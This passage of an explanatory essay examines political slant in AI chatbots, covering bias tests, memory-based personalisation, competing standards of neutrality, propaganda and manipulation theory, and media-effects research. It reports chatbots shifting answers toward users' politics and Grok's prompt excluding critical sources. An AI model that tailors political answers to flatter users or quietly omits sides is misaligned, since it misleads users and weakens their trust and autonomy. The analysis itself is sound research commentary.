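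A year later, the Post tested newer models with a different method and again placed Google and OpenAI at opposite ends. Gemini also came first in Anthropic's test. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one test explains OpenAI's poor results or Google's good ones. The public's judgment is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding of little or no bias on neutral questions, unless OpenAI's grader measures something different from what ordinary readers call bias. Simply telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

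Public ratings measure how slanted an answer seems to people. Raters can't notice that an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, and in the writing-assistant experiments most participants considered one-sided suggestions balanced. Raters may also mistake an accurate but unwelcome fact for slant.

AI judges can read far more answers than people can, but the two often disagree. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared three AI judges with three human raters on 100 answers, chosen from the part of the experiment where the AI judges agreed least with each other. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.626, which means the AI scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human scores. That may be enough to detect a lean across thousands of answers, but it is a poor basis for judging a single answer.

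A large sample largely cancels out random errors but not consistent ones. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A model with these biases, if used to judge a chatbot's answers, could make a balanced chatbot look left-leaning and miss far-right slant.

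### Answers that depend on the user

Testing a chatbot through an API is like testing it as a new user with no history. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy instead tested ChatGPT in 160 users' own accounts and found that the chatbot's memory shifted answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party, mainly by changing what the answers emphasized.

If the shift is the same size for both parties, memory puts the average answers to a Democrat and a Republican about 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an answer to a random Republican would be to the right of an answer to a random Democrat about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if memory made no difference. Few users would notice this even if they compared their answers.

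The design improves on API tests by including the system prompt, the search tools and ChatGPT's memory. However, the participants were all people willing to install a browser extension, and they could hide parts of an answer before sharing it. The two judges were AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so one was rating its own developer's product, though neither was told which answers had used memory.

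A chatbot can pick up a user's politics from the wording of a question, without any memory of the user. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models anyone can download and 4.2% for three closed commercial models. Changing the assumptions built into the questions had a larger effect. For example, one question might mention pressure on public services and another immigrants' contribution to economic growth. The researchers note that some of this effect may come from models replying to the assumption itself.

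Fortune (2025) reports that an MIT study of language models during the 2024 US election found that their answers changed, to varying degrees, when users added a statement of identity such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The study's data are public, according to *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), so later researchers have a baseline for detecting changes.

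In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users pressed chatbots twice for a direct answer, and some still got none. On abortion, GPT gave liberals and conservatives answers that matched their views, while Google's open model Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude stated its position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never to anyone else, but that position did not shift toward their views.

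Timoneda counts an answer that discusses a question without taking a position as a refusal, which helps explain why his rates are so much higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic trains Claude not to take sides on such subjects, so an answer that the company considers balanced can be a refusal by Timoneda's definition. All six systems adapted their answers to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user the same position, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. The models' reticence on politics therefore comes from developers' choices, made deliberately or through training, rather than from a limit on what the models can do.

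These results suggest that a chatbot may give a liberal and a conservative different accounts, each closer to the reader's own views, whereas a newspaper prints the same article for everyone. This fits poorly with the idea that a developer imposes one narrative on all users. The risk is then that people hear their existing opinions repeated, and CJR (2026) warns that they may be "insulated from the truth by the very tools they use to seek it".

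But users still see largely similar answers. The shift Princeton measured was small, and a slant in the default answer would reach supporters of both parties. Developers influence both the default and how far the model adapts to users. They can change how far it adapts without changing the average, as happened with Grok's answers on abortion. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can have a say in how these systems affect politics.

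### What counts as neutral

To call an answer slanted, a tester needs some idea of what an unslanted one would look like. People usually have one of three standards in mind: equal treatment of the sides, fidelity to the evidence, or closeness to the median opinion. They can require different answers to the same question. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, although Gallup polls have found majority support for it in the United States for decades. These are illustrations of how a chatbot might answer an American who asks whether the country should keep it:

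| Standard | A neutral answer |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Gives the best case for keeping it (just punishment, deterrence) and for abolishing it (the risk of executing innocent people, unequal sentencing), at similar length |
| Fidelity to evidence | Reports that courts have sentenced innocent people to death and that research has not established whether executions deter murder, and leaves open whether some murderers deserve to die |
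| Median opinion | Treats keeping it for murder as the mainstream position, because most Americans support it |

These answers differ on the facts mainly over deterrence. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. An answer that gives each side its best case could still present deterrence as a reason to keep the penalty. An answer that follows the evidence would say that studies have shown neither that executions deter murder nor that they don't. Supporters of the death penalty might see the second answer as slanted because it weakens one of their main arguments, even though every statement in it is accurate.

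Median public opinion is easy to measure but changes with time and place. In 1966 Gallup found more Americans against the death penalty than for it, so a chatbot that matched the median would have had to give the opposite answer then. It is also unclear whose median should apply when a German asks about American law.

Every test favours one of these standards, even if the tester doesn't intend it. Tests that use paired requests reward equal treatment. Comparing a model's answers with Pew's survey results makes public opinion the standard, and ratings by the public do the same less directly. None of these methods checks whether the answers are true, so two equally persuasive essays with equally weak evidence could pass Anthropic's test.

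Anthropic and OpenAI both combine accuracy with balance. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI asks for balanced coverage where several views are "legitimate". Both approaches are sensible, but somebody has to decide where a consensus exists and which views are legitimate. The US order on federal AI purchases asks for both truth and neutrality, so officials have to make the same judgments.

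### False balance

A model can do well on a test of balance by presenting a bad argument. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. This counts as presenting both sides under the Post's method, but many readers would call it false balance, which makes a weak position look as well supported as a strong one. The Decoder raises this objection to the whole test, because some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

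The Decoder's objection is strong when a question has a factual answer. It would be wrong to devote half of an answer about the causes of climate change to the views of people who deny that humans are warming the planet. The objection is much weaker for higher taxes on the wealthy or government health insurance for everyone, both of which GPT-5.5's answers favored in the Post's test. Researchers can estimate how much such a tax would raise, but not how much equality is worth. The objection therefore doesn't justify most one-sided answers on these kinds of subjects. The mostly firm answers on climate change and Nazism in Timoneda's study also suggest that a model can present several views on taxes without treating every question as open.

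The hard cases mix facts and values, and people disagree about how to separate them. Some would treat it as settled that people have a right to life and that the death penalty violates it, while others would say this is the question under debate.

### Is neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be completely neutral, because a moderate answer is also a political position and declining to answer tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even presenting all views respectfully favours values such as tolerance and civility. People with opinions also write and select the training data and rate the answers, and because of randomness, a model with no lean on average can still give a biased answer.

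*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) connects the problem with a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. An institution can try to be neutral in its procedures, aims or effects, and Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible. An accurate answer about tariffs and grocery prices may help opponents of tariffs even if nobody at the developer intended it. The chatbot could avoid that effect only by withholding relevant information.

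Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways for developers to approximate it. All of them have drawbacks. A model that refuses every political question treats both sides alike but informs nobody, and refusing one side more often is itself a bias. Presenting every reasonable view tells users more, but the answers get long, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the result can be false balance.

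Two of the eight approaches give opposite verdicts on personalisation. Under "uniform neutrality", a model should give nearly the same answer whoever asks. Fisher and colleagues write this as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model's answer, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about a user. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a model whose leaning matches their own. The effect of ChatGPT's memory is a small departure from uniform neutrality and a small step toward reflective neutrality. The same measurement could therefore count as a fault or as a feature, depending on which approach OpenAI had chosen.

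Another approach accepts that individual models lean and relies on competition between models with different leanings. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall writes that this could lead to either a healthy market of differing, informed views or a media system that billionaires control. The Post found little variety, since even the models sold as alternatives to "woke" AI leaned left more often than right. People would also need to know how each product leans to choose between them. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, says it would help if companies made their value systems clear, "so that when we are using them we know what we are using".

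## How these cases differ from crude propaganda

Researchers needed thousands of test questions to measure chatbots' slant, but most people recognise crude propaganda on sight. Its crudeness makes it less persuasive, though it can still help governments that use it.

### Hard and soft propaganda

Many Chinese viewers ridicule the main state television news, yet the government broadcasts it across the country every evening. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang, 2018) tested how people respond to such crude propaganda. In April 2016, users of a Chinese crowdsourcing site saw one of three real examples: a poem idolising Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking an outspoken property tycoon, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers had liked the state's New Year gala. A control group saw none of them. All 598 participants then gave their opinions of the country and its government, and said whether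 they would join a "collective walk", widely understood code for a protest.

The messages worsened people's opinion of the state by about 0.19 on an index with a range of five points, but they also reduced willingness to protest by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang explains that a government able to fill the media with messages nobody believes must be powerful, so opposing it looks dangerous. Huang's earlier *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) found a similar pattern among Chinese students: those with more political education were no more satisfied with the system, but they were more likely to think the regime strong and less willing to dissent. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the 2015 study, although it measured only what people said they would do. But *Doublespeak*, a study of China's sudden reversal of its COVID policy in 2022, argues that slogans can also encourage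 protests against local officials by showing that the central government is committed to a policy.

An AI company has no police, so it cannot frighten its users into silence. If its chatbot produced crude political messages, the company would lose trust without deterring dissent. A developer with political aims would therefore do better with soft propaganda.

Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, showed nationalist videos from television dramas, newscasts and social media to more than 6,800 people in China. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still measurable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition asking Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. But the videos did not change people's willingness to protest or their opinion of the government's performance. The videos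 worked by stirring emotion, whereas the most persuasive chatbots relied on large numbers of facts. Both the videos and the chatbots look ordinary, which gives people little reason to be on guard.

Chatbots seem to turn hard propaganda from Chinese state news into soft propaganda. Many of the scripts are official slogans and dry newspaper prose, which Huang classes as hard propaganda. A chatbot trained on them gives a calm answer that does not mention the government. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the researchers' fear that this will make state media control subtler and more persuasive. The fear is reasonable, but nobody has tested whether readers find the chatbot's version more convincing than the newspaper's.

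### Propaganda without lies, and manipulation without lies

Some definitions of propaganda require neither falsehood nor intent. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *Propaganda* (1962), described a "sociological" kind that spreads a society's way of life through films, advertising and schools, often without anyone planning it. By this definition, a model that absorbs the general outlook of English web text could be spreading propaganda. Most novels could be too, which makes the definition of little use for deciding whom to blame.

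In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley focuses on messages that appear to serve an ideal but tend to undermine it. Such messages can be true, and the people who spread them can be sincere. This description fits a chatbot that regularly leaves out one side while its developer advertises it as objective, but not one that openly takes a side.

Theories of manipulation focus more on the relationship between the influencer and the person influenced. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence and argue that its deepest harm is to people's autonomy. In one of their examples, your friends want you to drink less, so they post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide to stay sober. Your friends have manipulated you because you don't know they planned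 this, even though the articles are accurate and the decision is good for you. On this view, manipulators hide their influence deliberately, so a slant that a developer never noticed is not manipulation.

Klenk (2021) replies in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can be open. In Klenk's example, a marketing expert nearing 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she sees them, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk defines manipulation as trying to make someone think, feel or do something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for it. A developer that published a slanted system prompt would not meet a definition that requires hidden influence, but it might still meet Klenk's if it had chosen the wording only because it worked. Klenk also warns that if manipulation depends on people failing to notice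 it, governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators.

Psychologists call it "paltering" when someone uses true statements to give a false impression. Suppose a buyer asks whether a company's sales will grow next year. The seller expects them to stay flat but answers that they have grown every year for a decade. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter consider it more ethical than lying, but people who discover they have been misled this way judge it about as harshly as a lie.

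Every answer leaves something out, so a selective answer is not necessarily paltering. The seller palters because they know the truth and expect the buyer to infer something else. A developer would palter by instructing a chatbot to list only the findings against rent control, hoping users would think there were no others. When GPT-4o summarised a strike without political instructions, there was no sign that anyone intended to mislead users in this way.

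David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, describe a related practice in television called "partisan coverage filtering", in which an outlet covers the subjects that help one side and skips those that hurt it. Their study had 763 participants, who typically watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week (Fortune, 2022). PolitiFact reports that those who switched to CNN became more aware that a channel's choice of subjects follows an agenda. A channel can filter its coverage this way even if each of its reports is accurate, so viewers may need a second channel to notice what the first one skips.

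### The cases side by side

The first row describes the messages in Huang's experiment, for comparison.

| Case | Are the statements true? | Is the source visible? | Did anyone intend the tilt? | Does everyone get the same message? | Who can correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard propaganda in China | Often exaggerated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody, openly |
| Chinese state news in Western chatbots | Mixed | No | No evidence of it | No, it varies by language | Developers, by filtering |
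| OLMo's training data | Mixed | In the data, but not in the answers | No evidence of it | Mostly | Anyone able to retrain the model |
| Grok's instructions in 2025 | Mixed | Partly, through the published prompts | Yes, for some changes | Mostly | xAI, often after complaints |
| Grokipedia | Mostly, with errors | Yes, in citations | Musk wanted a different account, but perhaps not this tilt | Yes | Readers suggest, Grok decides |
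| Truth Search AI | Mostly | Yes, but not which sites it excludes | Probably | Unknown | Readers who try another search tool |
| Voting advice in Japan | Mostly opinion | Partly, in citations | No evidence of it | No, it depends on the voter's views | Developers, and publishers in part |
| GPT-4o's default history summaries | Yes | No | No evidence of it | Yes, in the experiment | Readers who check another account |
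| Writing assistants in experiments | Mostly opinion | No | Yes, the researchers | No, suggestions fit each text | Users who notice, and few did |
| DeepSeek on Chinese politics | Some false or incomplete | No | Yes, through government rules | No, it varies by language | Anyone able to retrain the model |

The chatbots differ from hard propaganda most in whether people can see the source and whether anyone intended the slant. A Chinese reader of a propaganda editorial knows who published it and why. Chatbot users usually can't see where the slant came from, and in about half of the chatbot cases there is no evidence that anyone wanted it.

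A developer could do the most harm by deliberately slanting accurate answers and hiding the slant. The clearest example comes from an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o a political outlook and readers saw only the history it wrote. Among real products, Grok came closest in February 2025, when its prompt ruled out some sources critical of Musk and Trump, but anyone could see that prompt by asking for it. The lack of a closer match among real products is only weak reassurance, because a developer that hid its slant well would not appear in the table.

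Truth Search AI fits neither kind of propaganda well. Its answers look like ordinary information, but they cite Fox News and the Epoch Times, and anyone on Trump's social network can guess its politics. DiResta compares it with Grokipedia and the campaign to change Wikipedia's rules on sources, two other attempts to change what people accept as fact, and calls it "in some ways" the most honest of the three. In her view it does not pretend to be neutral, so it resembles a partisan newspaper more than a disguised advertisement. But a reader who sees four outlets agree may not realise that the tool seems to draw on few others.

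Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 is also hard to classify. It was as crude as any hard propaganda, but there is no evidence that xAI wanted it, and it probably changed few people's views, except by making Grok seem unreliable.

### Three developers with the same data

Imagine three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that train identical models on the same 640 articles about tariffs. Of these, 480 stress the cost to shoppers and 160 stress factory jobs. The developers arrived at this collection in different ways:

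- **Alder** used everything its crawler found. The crawler happened to miss many small local sites.
- **Birch** collected 600 articles about costs and 400 about jobs, then ran a spam filter that keeps every tidy page and one in five badly formatted ones. Of the articles about costs, 450 were tidy, compared with 100 of those about jobs.
- **Cedar** collected the same 1,000 articles as Birch and wanted users to think of tariffs as a cost. It tried several filters and chose Birch's because of its tilt.

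The filter pays no attention to what an article argues:

articles about costs: 450 + (150 ÷ 5) = 480

articles about jobs: 100 + (300 ÷ 5) = 160

On the day of release, the three chatbots affect their users equally. If a researcher later reports the tilt, Alder can collect more local sites and Birch can change its filter. Cedar, however, has a reason to deny the problem, or to fix the data and move the tilt into post-training. It can also choose which subjects to tilt before an election. Over several years, Cedar would probably have the largest effect.

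The developers also deserve different amounts of blame. Alder chose to accept the web as it was, but it had little reason to suspect this particular gap. Birch was somewhat careless, because it could easily have checked what its filter did to political articles. Cedar misled its users, at least if it presented the chatbot as neutral. Only Cedar manipulated anyone, because both definitions, including Klenk's, require an aim. Only Cedar would violate the American purchasing order, and then only if it had not disclosed what it did. But if Alder or Birch learns of the tilt and leaves it in place because it likes the result, its position becomes much closer to Cedar's.

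An outsider who has only the chatbots' answers cannot tell the three apart. An auditor with the original pages and the filters could see that Alder removed nothing and that Birch's filter treats tidy pages about jobs the same as tidy pages about costs. The formatting therefore explains Birch's tilt. The auditor would rightly clear Birch, but would also wrongly clear Cedar, which used the same filter. The auditor would have caught Cedar only if Cedar had been clumsier and deleted articles about jobs directly, because tidy pages about jobs would then be missing.

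To prove Cedar's motive, someone would need internal messages, records of the filters it rejected or an employee's account. The training-data summaries that the EU and California require contain none of these. Regulators could more easily judge a developer by the slant of its answers and its response to reported problems, though they would need an agreed measure of slant.

### What editors and search engines already do

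Newspaper editors have always chosen which stories to print, and search engines rank some pages above others. A chatbot that stresses grocery bills over factory jobs does what many newspapers do every day. Selection is therefore neither new nor avoidable, but research on older media shows that it can still have serious effects.

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, started in October 1996 and was available in about 20% of American towns by November 2000. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years because their cable companies signed agreements at different times. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used this nearly accidental difference in timing to compare voting in 9,256 towns. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. The towns that got the channel had not been moving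 toward the Republicans before it launched. They estimate the effect at about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida, and that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending on who counts as a viewer.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found a serious error in those data. Nearly 40% of the places that the earlier study counted as lacking Fox News did have it. With better data, the effect falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Martin and Yurukoglu also developed another method, based on the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable system. Watching 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week for this reason raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people affected. From a model of viewers and voters, they estimated how much of the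 vote Republicans would have lost without the channel:

- 2000: 0.46 points
- 2004: 3.59 points
- 2008: 6.34 points

Good Authority published a sceptical response during the 2016 campaign. Increasing Fox News viewing from 2.5 minutes to an hour a week would multiply the effect by 24, to about 7 points, only if every minute were equally persuasive. Published estimates also tend to be too high, because researchers often discard results near zero. The estimate for 2000 is more secure, since two different methods put it below half a point. A later study by Ash and colleagues, as described in PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades*, found an advantage for Republicans, so the channel's influence probably did not end in 2000.

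Fox News also gives a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline in its effect between 2000 and 2004, even though viewers had years to learn its politics. The comparison with chatbots is limited, however, because regular Fox viewers watch many hours a week and hear commentators argue for a side, while most chatbot users ask about politics only occasionally.

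Search engines are a closer comparison. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine that put pages favouring one candidate at the top. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

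Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, showed that this figure is misleading. The most realistic of the experiments took place in India, just before a real election with three main candidates. Each of three groups saw rankings that favoured a different candidate:

| Group | Participants | Votes gained by the favoured candidate | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 709 | 29 | 4% |
| 2 | 688 | 16 | 2% |
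| 3 | 753 | 32 | 4% |

Epstein and Robertson added the three gains together and divided by the 728 people who had supported the favoured candidates from the start:

(29 + 16 + 32) ÷ 728 = 77 ÷ 728 ≈ 10.6%

A real search engine would favour one candidate, so adding up the gains of all three makes little sense. The researchers reached about 20% by also leaving out people who had turned against the favoured candidate. Zweig still considers a shift of 2% to 4% important in a close election. She is much more critical of Epstein's claim that rankings can shift up to 80% of some groups, because anyone who examines enough small groups will find a large effect in one of them by chance.

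In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the method with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinions about the topic they searched for. They report effects of 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. These percentages again make the effect look larger than it is. On artificial intelligence, the number of people who chose the favoured view rose from 124 to 155, which is an increase of 25% but a net shift of only 31 of the 246 people in the two groups, or about 13%. A 13% shift is still large for 15 minutes or less of searching.

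In ProMarket, Epstein claimed that Google has probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments don't support a claim that strong. They show how biased rankings can affect people who see little other information, but not that Google biased its rankings or that voters had so little else to go on.

In these experiments, participants could reach every page on both sides, and only the order differed. A chatbot goes further by choosing a few pages and merging them into one text, so users may never see a link to any side it left out.

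### Rival chatbots and missing bylines

Competition can weaken the effect of a slant. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, and the viewers who switched to CNN learned something about how channels choose their subjects. Chatbot users can switch even more easily, because several good products are free.

But competition helps much less when rivals share the same slant. Developers train on similar collections of web text, and the Washington Post found little political variety among their products when it tested them. Someone who asks four chatbots about tariffs and gets four answers that focus on grocery bills may take the agreement as confirmation, although all four models may have learned from the same articles. Competition protects better against a company that changes its own chatbot, as xAI did, because the change stands out against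 rival chatbots.

Competition also depends on how many companies make the underlying models. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news channels could influence elections substantially more if fewer owners controlled them. Many AI products sold under different brands run on a few companies' models, so one change to a widely used model can alter answers in many products on the same day. A newspaper owner who wanted a similar effect would have to persuade many editors, any of whom could refuse or tell a rival paper.

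A slanted newspaper is easy to examine because critics can buy a copy and read what everyone else read, but a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person. Epstein and Li similarly complain that search results vanish after use and leave no record for investigators. Chatbots often save answers in each user's history, but outsiders who want to study them must either get enough users to share their histories or ask the chatbot questions themselves.

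Readers find it harder to allow for bias in a chatbot's answer because it has no byline, only the product's name. A reader of a column on tariffs can find out that its author works for a steel company. Familiarity with propaganda may not help readers either. In an experiment on Chinese propaganda, *Hard and Soft Propaganda* (Du, 2022) found that exposure to both kinds made people better at recognising hard propaganda as political but worse at recognising soft propaganda.

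Chatbots have an advantage over newspapers and television because users can ask for the other side, and the Swedish study found that models usually follow such instructions. Someone who reads that tariffs raise grocery bills can get the best case for tariffs within seconds, often from the same chatbot. This helps people who suspect an answer is incomplete or who habitually ask for opposing arguments, but it does little for someone who assumes the first answer is complete.
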